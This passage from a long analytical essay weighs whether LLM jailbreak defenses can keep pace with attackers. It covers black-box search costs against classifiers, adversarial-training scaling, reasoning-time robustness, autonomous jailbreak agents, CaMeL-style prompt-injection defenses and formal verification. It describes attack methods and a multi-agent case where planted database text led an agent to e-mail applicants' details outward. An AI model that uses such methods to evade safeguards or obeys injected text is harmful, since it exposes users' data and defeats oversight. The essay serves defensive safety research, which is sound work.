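Automated black-box search has also beaten these classifiers. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report that it took about $330 and 660,000 queries against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about $210 and 800,000 queries against the input filter on OpenAI's GPT-5. The query totals include many that triggered flags.

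The dollar figures leave out months of research and development. The Anthropic test was in late November 2025, days before the company began testing the probe-based design on live traffic, so the result may not apply to that design. Still, Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty program's standard for a universal jailbreak.

The researchers used accounts that were exempt from bans, but an ordinary attacker would have had to replace accounts as the company closed them. Suppose a tenth of the 660,000 queries trigger a flag, and the company closes an account after 20 flags. The attacker then needs 3,300 accounts. At $10 each to set up, they cost $33,000, a hundred times as much as the queries. These numbers are invented, but they show how bans can add far more to the price of an attack than the filter does alone. Companies can raise the price further by requiring proof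 of identity or linking accounts that behave alike.

Wrongful refusals limit how strict such a rule can be. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless queries, a customer who sends 10,000 of them can expect five flags, well short of a ban. A chemist whose work resembles the forbidden subjects could reach 20 flags much sooner.

Davies and colleagues conclude that companies should monitor queries in batches as well as one at a time. OpenAI does some of this for GPT-5.6, using automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations and may catch people who split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. OpenAI estimates that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for previous models. It acknowledges that the safeguards also interfere with harmless work, and lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable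 model.

Monitoring helps least against attacks that need few attempts. A skilled person may trigger far fewer flags than an automated search, and someone who gets a working jailbreak from someone else may trigger none.

### Patches and bounties

Fast patching reduces the number of answers an attacker gets from each jailbreak. If a jailbreak costs $1,400 to find and yields 10,000 answers before the company blocks it, each answer costs 14 cents, compared with $140 if the company blocks it after ten. Patching is less useful when a single answer could do great harm, because the attacker may already have it when the patch arrives.

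The developer also has to learn about the jailbreak, so OpenAI plans to keep running its automated search while it sells GPT-5.6. Even if the developer learns of a jailbreak, a patch may block only one version of the attack, as the Institute expected with OpenAI's fixes.

Bounties give people a reason to report a jailbreak instead of keeping or selling it. Anthropic's top reward of $35,000 is 25 times the assumed labor cost of a seven-hour attack, so an expert motivated by money would profit from reporting it. An attacker who wants the weapon has no such reason, so bounties help against that person only if someone else finds and reports the same weakness first.

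### Public weights and private copies

Most of these measures depend on the company running the model and seeing the attacker's attempts. The table shows what happens when that isn't so:

| Measure | Attacker works only through the company's service | Attacker practices on a copy first | Attacker has the model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and internal monitors | Block many attempts | Block fewer, because the attacker can practice without limit | Fail, because the attacker can switch them off |
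| Account bans and query monitoring | Work best against attacks that need many queries | Miss the practice and can catch only the final attempts | Fail, because there are no accounts or queries to watch |
| Fast patching | Works once the company learns of the attack | Still works, and may break an attack tuned to an older version | Fails for copies that people have already downloaded |
| Bounties | Reveal weaknesses the company can fix | Do the same | Help only with later releases |

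An attacker who could practice on an exact copy might make all 660,000 attempts without the company flagging any of them. The price would then fall back towards the cost of computation. Companies can prevent this by keeping their filters private, which forces attackers to practice on substitutes. Attacks often become much less effective on a different system, as most of the strings did in the transfer test by Ehghaghi and colleagues.

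With open weights, anyone can also train away the model's refusals, so the developer has to rely on the model never having learned dangerous material. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing such material from the training data of open protein models was effective and selective, but the effect did not necessarily last after further training.

Open models also limit how long a company's safeguards remain useful, because an attacker can wait for an open model with the same abilities. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, open models were six to ten months behind. AISI's trends report calls this kind of delay an "adaptation buffer". In cybersecurity, defenders could use it to find and fix software flaws before attackers have the same tools.

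The buffer lasts only as long as every model with the dangerous ability has strong safeguards. Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker stopped by one company can try another company's model, and they found some leading models far cheaper to jailbreak than others. A company can therefore raise the cost of misusing its own model to almost any level without raising the cost of causing the harm.

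## Does the gap close as models and compute grow?

Experts can still find jailbreaks in some well-defended systems within hours, but both sides will have far more computing power in a few years. Which side benefits depends on where the growth occurs. Developers can build larger models, use more compute to train them against attacks, or let them compute for longer before answering. Attackers can also become more capable, increasingly by using AI models to find jailbreaks.

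### Training larger models against attacks

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how model size and adversarial training affect how much computation an attack needs. They used two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They turned most of the models into classifiers, because the smallest ones are too weak to work as chatbots and a classifier's errors are easy to count. The six classification tasks were detecting spam, judging film reviews, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, choosing the more harmless one, matching passwords and comparing word lengths. A seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests.

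All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the input. The first tries random strings until one works. The second uses gradients to improve a 10-token string. The third, BEAST, builds a 25-token string one token at a time, keeping the most promising candidates.

Without adversarial training, larger classifiers were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded on almost 100% of inputs against the smallest Pythia model and on less than 20% against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Larger chat models resisted the attack better, which Howe and colleagues attribute to the safety training those models had already received.

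The researchers then trained the classifiers against the gradient attack. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 altered inputs to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. More rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more total computation because each round requires more.

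### Doubling on both sides

The main result is a plot for Pythia models on the spam task. The horizontal axis shows the computation spent on adversarial training, D. The vertical axis shows the computation an attacker must spend on one input to reach a 2% success rate, A. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means

A = c · D^s

where c is a constant. With a slope of 1, doubling D would double A. Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 at every model size, so an attacker can keep up with a defender who doubles the training budget by less than doubling the attack budget. They don't give numerical slopes, so the following table uses 0.7 as an illustration:

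| Growth in the defender's training compute | Growth in the compute needed for 2% success | Attacker's surplus if both budgets grow equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| 10 times | 5 times | 2 times |
| 100 times | 25 times | 4 times |
| 1,000 times | 126 times | 8 times |

An attacker with a surplus can push the success rate above 2%.

The slope describes how the balance changes, but a defender can start from a strong position. In one comparison on the spam task, an attack using a millionth of the model's pretraining compute succeeded 50% of the time. Adversarial training with a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute cut the success rate to under 10%. That training used as much compute as ten such attacks, but the defender does it only once, while the attacker has to run a new attack for every input.

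For a given amount of training computation, larger models took more computation to attack. Howe and colleagues argue that if this continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more computation than defending it. But part of the increase arises simply because bigger models take more computation to run, as with the risk-compute results of Ehghaghi and colleagues. Suppose a model with ten times the parameters needs the same number of training rounds and withstands the same number of attack steps. Attack and defense then both take ten times the computation, and neither side gains. The defender gains only if larger models learn more from each round or withstand more steps.

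Some evidence suggests that larger models learn more from defensive training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalyzed the Pythia data with a method fixed in advance. The training computation needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger would therefore need about four times as much computation for defensive training. An attack with a fixed number of steps would take ten times as much, so the ratio of attack to defense computation would shift in the defender's favor by a factor of about 2.5.

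The training method varied with model size, which makes this comparison less certain. Howe and colleagues strengthened the attack from 8 to 64 steps over the course of training, but the largest models trained for only 5 rounds and the smallest for 60. By round five, the largest model was training on the full 64-step attack, while the smallest was still training on attacks of about 13 steps. This difference could explain some of the larger models' apparently faster learning. The advantage of size was also weaker in Qwen2.5, where models of different sizes improved at similar rates and ended up closer together.

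Canale also proves that measurements on small models can be misleading when several kinds of failure are mixed together. In this invented example, the cost of correcting a common failure grows as N^0.4 and the cost of correcting a rare one grows as N^1.2:

| Model size (smallest = 1) | Cost of the common failure | Cost of the rare failure | Exponent since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 | – |
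| 10 | 249 | 16 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 625 | 251 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 1,570 | 3,980 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 3,940 | 63,100 | 1.08 |

A developer who stopped at size 100 would expect safety costs to grow much more slowly than the model, but by size 10,000 they are growing faster than the model. The proof assumes that each cost follows its own power law, so it doesn't show that real costs behave this way. Still, a trend measured up to 12 billion parameters is a weak basis for forecasting the costs of much larger models.

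### Attacks that the training did not include

The 2% curves assume that the attacker uses the same method the defender trained against. Howe and colleagues also tested what happens when the attacker switches:

| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | Did the protection carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack, text added at the end | BEAST, also at the end | Yes, at every size |
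| Gradient attack, up to 64 steps | The same attack with 128 steps | Yes, at every size |
| Gradient attack, text added at the end | Gradient attack, text inserted 90% of the way through | Mostly for large models; small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| Gradient attack, text added at the end | Gradient attack, text added at the start | Not reliably at any size |
| Random strings | Gradient attack | Weakly, and more for small models than for large ones |

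The third row supports the hope that larger models generalize better. The fourth suggests that this generalization is limited, because moving the same kind of string to the other end of the input got around the training. Howe and colleagues ran that test only once per model because it was expensive. They also report that the slopes become worse for the defender when the attack or its position changes.

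A person writing a jailbreak can change far more than the position of a string. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) models this as a contest in which the attacker combines skills and the defender spreads a fixed capacity over the possible combinations. With 50 skills, there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. A defender who can cover 1,000 combinations could cover 82% of the pairs but only 5% of the sets of three. This calculation treats every combination as a separate problem. If training on pairs also protected against sets of three, the defender would do much better, so the argument again depends on how well larger models generalize.

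### The earlier record with images

Researchers had already tried to extrapolate robustness for image classifiers. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained hundreds of networks on artificial images resembling CIFAR-10. They varied the network size and the number and quality of the images, then fitted formulas for robustness at the usual limit of 8/255 on changes to each pixel.

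The formulas helped them train a network that beat the previous record with the same training computation and less than a third of the parameters. Their best network classified 73.71% of attacked pictures correctly. But they estimated that matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading GPUs of the time. That is up to a billion times the computation used to train their best network, which took somewhat more than 10^21 operations. Two years later, the best network in Bunzel's comparison, described earlier, reached 75.28%.

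Even with unlimited computation, the accuracy predicted by the formulas levels off at about 90%. To find out why, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network got wrong. They and GPT-4 could not reliably identify 727 of these pictures, because the attack had made the object unrecognizable or turned it into something else. If people identified all the other pictures correctly, they would average 90.46% on the whole set, close to the predicted ceiling. The threat model therefore included changes that alter the correct answer, a problem that more computation cannot fix.

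The estimate of 10^30 operations applies to 2024 training methods, and a better method could lower it. It also doesn't apply directly to chatbots. But it is a clear case where robustness kept improving with scale, though far too slowly to solve the problem.

### Thinking longer before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them think for longer without retraining them. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether longer thinking makes two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack.

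In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, such as the correct answer plus one. With the attacker's effort held fixed, the attack's success rate generally fell towards zero as the model thought for longer. The same happened in most settings when the researchers hid malicious instructions in a web page. The researchers had not trained the models on these attacks, so the defense didn't depend on predicting them.

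Forty human testers also tried to get o1-preview to break OpenAI's content rules, without knowing how long the model was set to think. They collected 20 successful prompts at each of five settings, and the researchers then tried those prompts at the other settings:

| | Level 1 (shortest thinking) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (longest thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
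| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Testers needed about twice as many attempts at the longest setting as at the shortest. Each average comes from only 20 successes, so chance alone could shift it by a fifth or more. There is also no trend across the three middle settings.

Extra thinking didn't help when an AI attacker could reword harmful requests freely. The attacker got an answer within a few attempts at every level of thinking. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to ambiguous rules than to a failure of the model. The attacker usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, which left a question with legitimate uses that the rules may allow the model to answer. More thinking can help a model apply a rule only where the developer has decided what counts as harm.

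The researchers also found that attackers can exploit the model's thinking. One attack got the model to think less, which worked well against o1-mini and less well against o1-preview. A monitor could flag unusually short thinking. At all but the lowest setting, the attack also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model thought longest than in typical cases, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

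Later work on open models confirms that the benefit depends on the type of attack. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, raised the thinking limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens on 12 models. At the higher limit, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from about 35%. It also got better at keeping a secret stored in its prompt. The models' refusal rates on plainly harmful requests hardly changed.

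Longer thinking is a liability if the attacker can read it. If each token has a small chance p of revealing something harmful, the chance that at least one of L tokens does so is

1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is 1 in 10,000, this probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues counted harmful content in the thinking as a failure, robustness on harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as thinking grew longer. Companies can hide the thinking, but anyone running an open model can always read it.

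Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, suggest why thinking does so little against harmful requests. They trained a linear probe on four open reasoning models to predict, from the model's internal state at the first token of its thinking, whether it would refuse. Given one prompt that the model went on to refuse and one that it answered, the probe ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. Turning thinking on left the usual decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Three models became more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth refused more of both, so each improved on one kind of request and got worse on the other. Forcing the models to think for longer than they normally would didn't help either.

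These were fairly small models, and a developer could train a larger one to use its thinking better. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra thinking improves robustness more in models that are already robust, for example through adversarial training. This might explain why even the benefit against injected instructions is inconsistent. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), attacks on Qwen-Flash succeeded more often with thinking turned on in nearly all scenarios. The success rate of one type of attack on a simulated banking assistant rose from 33% to 66%, perhaps because a model that thinks is better at carrying out the attacker's instructions.

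Thinking time is a weaker defense against jailbreaks than the first results suggested. It works best when a developer can state the rule exactly, such as "ignore everything in this block".

### The difference in capability

A more capable model may detect a trick that works on a weaker one. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. The researchers first removed the attacking models' safety training so that these models would not refuse the task. Each attacker used four published methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request.

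The researchers measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. They converted each score p to ln(p/(1 − p)), so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. If δ is the attacker's converted score minus the target's, the typical relationship was

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(1.73δ − 0.79)))

This is an S-shaped curve. An attacker that is exactly as capable as its target succeeds on about 31% of requests. The table applies the formula to the strongest attacking model, which scored about 62%, and to a human attacker, whom Panfilov and colleagues assume would score 89.8%:

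| Target's score | Attacker scoring 62% | Attacker scoring 89.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 68% | 98% |
| 62% | 31% | 89% |
| 82% | 7% | 59% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.04% | 0.7% |

Panfilov and colleagues conclude that human testers will become less effective as models overtake them. The bottom of the table is extrapolated, because a test of 50 requests can't measure a rate below 2%. A knowledge test is also a crude measure of a human attacker. People learn from each attempt, reuse tricks across requests and rarely stop at 25 attempts. The UK AI Security Institute's experts were still finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol more than a year after the forecast.

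Safety training can matter more than capability. Four early Llama models resisted even much stronger attackers, probably because their developer had trained them to refuse very readily or had used adversarial training. In the Institute's comparison mentioned earlier, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

The formula is also less reassuring for defenders than the forecast for humans suggests, because the success rate depends on the difference in capability, δ, not on the target's level. Attackers can use open models, and the best of these are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. If open models keep pace, δ and the success rate stay about the same, however capable both sides become.

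### Attackers that work unaided

AI models can already run jailbreak attempts from start to finish. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff and colleagues, 2025), four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, tried to break other models' safeguards through conversation. A later update to the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) gives their overall success rate as 97.14%. The survey also describes billion-parameter attackers that learned to jailbreak much larger models through reinforcement learning. A small model trained for jailbreaking can therefore do far better at it than its score on a knowledge test would suggest. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may not capture this.

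AI models can also invent attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents with access to the target's weights repeatedly modified and tested attack programs. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that classifies harmful content, the resulting attacks succeeded on up to 80% of new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 30 existing methods succeeded on at most 50%.

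Until recently, this kind of work required expert researchers, whose time was a large part of the cost of a new attack. Automation lowers that cost for anyone with access to a capable model. Developers can use the same agents, and they can run them on their own models' weights before release, while outsiders can only test the public service. *Claudini* recommends this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any new defense. It would make adaptive testing affordable for groups that can't hire a team of experts, but passing the test wouldn't prove that no successful attack exists.

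### Testing old attackers and new ones

The best argument that the gap will close starts with how larger models respond to adversarial training. They seem to learn more from each round, and they carry some of that protection over to slightly different attacks. A capable model can also recognize a disguised request that a weaker one would miss. The developer pays for training once, while every attacker must pay for a new search whenever the safeguards change. If these advantages grow together, the cost of finding a jailbreak could rise faster than the cost of the defense.

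The gap may persist because attackers adapt too. At every model size Howe and colleagues tested, an attacker could match the defender's extra training with a smaller proportional increase in effort. Small changes to the attack defeated much of the training, and agents are making new attacks easier to invent. Extra thinking by the model does little to stop requests whose harmfulness is unclear, and the requests most useful to an attacker often have legitimate uses.

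The case that the gap will persist is currently stronger because it relies on measured results at existing model sizes, while the case that it will close extrapolates a trend that is clear in only one of two model families. But much of the evidence on both sides comes from small models, and a better training method could change the trends.

One experiment could separate the two. Canale recommends testing each model in a family both with a fixed attacker and with one that grows with the target. For successive releases from one company, the fixed attacker would be last year's best program with last year's budget. The growing attacker would use the newest models and methods, with a budget that rises in proportion to the company's spending on defense. It would have to include methods invented after the company finished training.

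If the company spends ten times as much on defense and the growing attacker then needs 30 times as much computation per jailbreak, the gap is closing. If the attacker needs only three times as much, the gap is widening, even if last year's attacker now fails completely. The rise in expert hours that the UK AI Security Institute reported is the closest available measurement, but without the companies' spending figures it doesn't show whether the gap is closing. Canale found no earlier paper that directly measured how the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target grows with model size.

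### Costlier attacks and cheaper proofs

Even if growth in models and compute makes jailbreaks much harder to find, proving that none exists may not get easier, and could get harder. A verifier has to bound more units in a larger model. Longer thinking adds thousands of intermediate tokens, chosen partly at random, and a proof would have to cover every possible sequence of them. Adversarial training makes attacks harder to find, but the resulting networks are still hard to verify, as Melis and colleagues noted for image classifiers.

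Testing can also become more expensive as a system gets safer. To show that random search would cost an attacker at least a given amount, a tester must spend about three times that amount, so demonstrating a tenfold rise in the attacker's cost takes a test ten times larger. AI-written proofs may reduce the labor of verification, but only for properties that can be stated formally, which do not yet include "gives no real help with a weapon."

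## Can guarantees be made cheaper by verifying the software around the model?

A developer who can't prove anything useful about a language model may still be able to prove something about the ordinary software that runs it. Many AI systems now work as agents, which send e-mails, move files or make payments by calling programs known as tools. The model only proposes these actions, and conventional code carries them out. If that code reliably refuses a forbidden action, the developer doesn't need to know which inputs could make the model propose it.

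### How CaMeL handles untrusted text

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known design of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. It protects agents against prompt injection by keeping outside text, which may contain hidden instructions, away from the model that makes the decisions.

It uses two language models. Before seeing any outside text, the privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that sets out every step. The quarantined model reads the outside text and extracts what the program needs, such as a name or a date, but can't call any tools. The interpreter that runs the program stores these values without showing them to the privileged model.

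*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent has to tell Bob about a meeting. The program reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in them, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a fourth step, because the program is already complete. But the attacker might get the quarantined model to return the wrong address.

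CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy (a short Python function) checks the labels and allows or denies the call. A policy that accepts only addresses from a trusted source would block the message to Bob.

An attacker could post an astronomical number of different messages, but one rule covers them all because any address taken from them has the same label. The same kind of shortcut worked in the example with 50 switches, where a filter turned every variant into the same text. But the rule would also block the message if the address were correct.

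### What the guarantee covers and costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's main guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means the agent can follow only a plan that depends on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Outside text can still influence which branch of the plan the agent takes. If the plan is to pay an invoice when it is overdue and file it otherwise, a forged invoice could trigger a payment unless a policy stops it.

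Planning without seeing the data makes agents less useful. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The privileged model has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers first had to add a description of the output format to every tool. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, as comparable to that of an undefended agent, so the loss evidently varies with the tasks and models.

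Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without policies, which can block additional tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with policies on 97 AgentDojo tasks that contained no attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The agent completed 49 tasks. In another 22, the plan didn't do what the user asked. The policies blocked at least 17 of the remaining 26, all false alarms in the sense that nobody was attacking.

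The guarantee also doesn't automatically extend to teams of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, in which a coordinator directed one agent that read a database and another that sent messages. The coordinator included a summary of the database records in its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated everything from the coordinator as trusted. Text that the researchers had planted in the database thus became a trusted instruction, and the messaging agent e-mailed job applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers proved that any hierarchy of two or more agents has this weakness if some tool returns untrusted data and the agents can freely pass results to each other.

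Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The table shows how often prompt injections succeeded in 949 test cases per model:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
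| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These attacks came from an existing benchmark, so the zero for unprotected GPT-5.5 is weak evidence of how it would do against an adaptive attacker. The zeros for multi-CaMeL are more convincing because they are supported by an argument from its design, which also covers untried attacks. Multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

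The argument assumes that the interpreter tracks every label correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that even restricted Python has features that make programs hard to analyze and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a formal check of the plan before the agent calls any tool. It translates the plan into a finite set of states, and a program called a model checker examines every path through them. The check can enforce rules about order, such as "disconnect a computer only after someone has approved it", which CaMeL's separate checks can't easily express. CaMeLoT fully reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo. The others depend on facts available only while the agent runs, such as who has access to a file.

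### Forbidden actions and harmful answers

CaMeL's policies rely on tests a program can run, such as whether an address came from the user. Harm has no formal definition, so a program can't test an answer for it in the same way. CaMeL also trusts the user, who is the attacker in a jailbreak. A request for weapon instructions would reach the privileged model as trusted input, and the agent could answer it without calling a forbidden tool. In a prompt injection, an attacker might still get the quarantined model to write a false summary, which the agent would then deliver to the right person.

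Limits on actions can still reduce the damage from a jailbreak when the model has to carry out the harmful act itself. If the surrounding code connects an agent only to approved computers, a user who jailbreaks the agent can't use it to attack other computers directly. But the user could still ask the agent to write an attack program, then run that program themselves elsewhere.

### The falling price of software proofs

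Until recently, proving that even a small program works correctly took years. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, a rate of about 435 lines of code per person-year.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would change the economics of verifying software. A proof checker is a small program that rejects any invalid proof, so a language model that makes a mistake can try again. The defender then needs only one success, and a computer can recognize it, which is an advantage the attacker normally has. The defender gains this advantage only once somebody has written down what to prove.

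Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported in October that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved the following for 239 of these tests:

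- The program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.
- This holds for every input under 64 MB.
- The program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux.

There are more than 10^150,000,000 possible inputs under 64 MB, so no amount of testing could have established this. The proofs don't show that the libraries are free of other bugs, or that they work correctly when a different program calls them differently. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that the proofs don't cover faulty hardware or libraries that a program loads while running. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, and patched some of the code.

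The work took a few weeks. Even if all 15 people named on Anthropic's post had worked on it full time for a month, it would have taken only 1.25 person-years. That figure leaves out the cost of computation and of Theorem's earlier work. The comparison with seL4 is also uneven, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires, which is much more than showing that it doesn't crash. OpenNET puts the new proofs at about 180 million lines, and *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts them at a billion. At either length, people could not have written them by hand in a few weeks.

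Proofs about compiled code hold even if the compiler has bugs, but they require a model of the processor. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a proof for a complete program on x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more common.

OpenNET describes another result that is closer to what CaMeL would need. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows the language's rules. The interpreter gave the same result as the standard one on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs. The other 850 or so involved known special cases, so even a proved program can differ from the one it is supposed to match. A proof for CaMeL would also have to cover how it tracks labels.

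### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending proofs from software to the effects that an AI system has on the world. The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. The verifier may instead provide a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

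For example, suppose an AI system controls the heater of a chemical tank that must never exceed 150°C. In the world model, the tank warms by at most 3 degrees per minute when the heater is on and never warms when it is off. A simple controller checks the temperature every two minutes and keeps the heater off whenever the reading is 140 or more. If the tank starts below 140, it can warm by at most 6 degrees between readings, so it stays below 146 whatever the AI system does.

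If a blocked pipe makes the tank warm by 6 degrees per minute, the tank could reach almost 152 degrees. The proof contains no error, but it relies on a world model that was wrong.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that this problem is unavoidable for most serious risks, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects similarly in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one proposal would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

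Supporters reply that their claim is weaker than the one the critics attack. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a world model needs only enough detail for the specification in question, and it can use deliberately cautious assumptions where knowledge is lacking. In the example, a developer who was unsure about the pipes could assume that the tank might warm by 6 degrees per minute and switch the heater off at 138. Agustin Martinez Suñe, replying to Dickson, adds that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because the specification can refer to probabilities.

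Using probabilities answers the charge that supporters demand certainty, but a probability calculated from a wrong world model is also wrong. A cautious world model is the better reply, and it works well for the tank because one number covers everything that might go wrong. In biology, a model cautious enough to be reliable might have to treat almost any unfamiliar molecule as dangerous, and then only a system that did nothing would meet the specification. A critic commenting on the post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* raises the same problem for manipulation, asking how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology. The proposal is therefore much more promising for machines in controlled surroundings than for a chatbot that talks to the public.

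### When the specification is missing

The 123 libraries were good candidates for automated proof partly because they all had the same simple requirement, which the existing fuzz tests already expressed. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. Keles similarly argues that a proof checker can confirm the proof, but people still have to judge whether the definitions and models describe the real system.

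AI can help write specifications too. ScienceToStartup, summarizing a study from May 2026, reports that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a programming benchmark, and that a stricter automatic check accepted 81.3%. But a programming problem comes with a description of what the program should do, and nobody has an equally clear description of a harmful answer, so a model asked to formalize "no real help with a weapon" would have to make up the definition itself.

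Cheaper proofs can still make a chatbot's safeguards more reliable, as these examples show:

| Property | Can a developer state it formally? | What a proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt goes through the input filter | Yes | Whether the filter recognizes a reworded request |
| The service sends no more text once the output filter flags an answer | Yes | Whether the filter flags harmful answers |
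| An agent sends files only to addresses that the user supplied | Yes | Whether the user intends harm |
| No answer gives real help with a weapon | No | – |

Proving the second property would have ruled out the output-filter bug in the first trial of Anthropic's classifiers. Most jailbreaks work by finding a wording that the filter misses, and none of these proofs would make that harder.

The largest benefit may come from verifying the software that attackers target. If a library provably can't crash on any input under 64 MB, then within the limits of the proof, an attacker can't crash it even with a fully jailbroken model. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* doubts most of the proposal but considers software security a part worth saving. Verifying software helps only with cyberattacks, since nobody can rewrite the human body to remove its weaknesses to a pathogen.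 It does avoid having to define a harmful answer, because the specification describes the library and not the chatbot.

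## What can a safety case claim when robustness cannot be proved?

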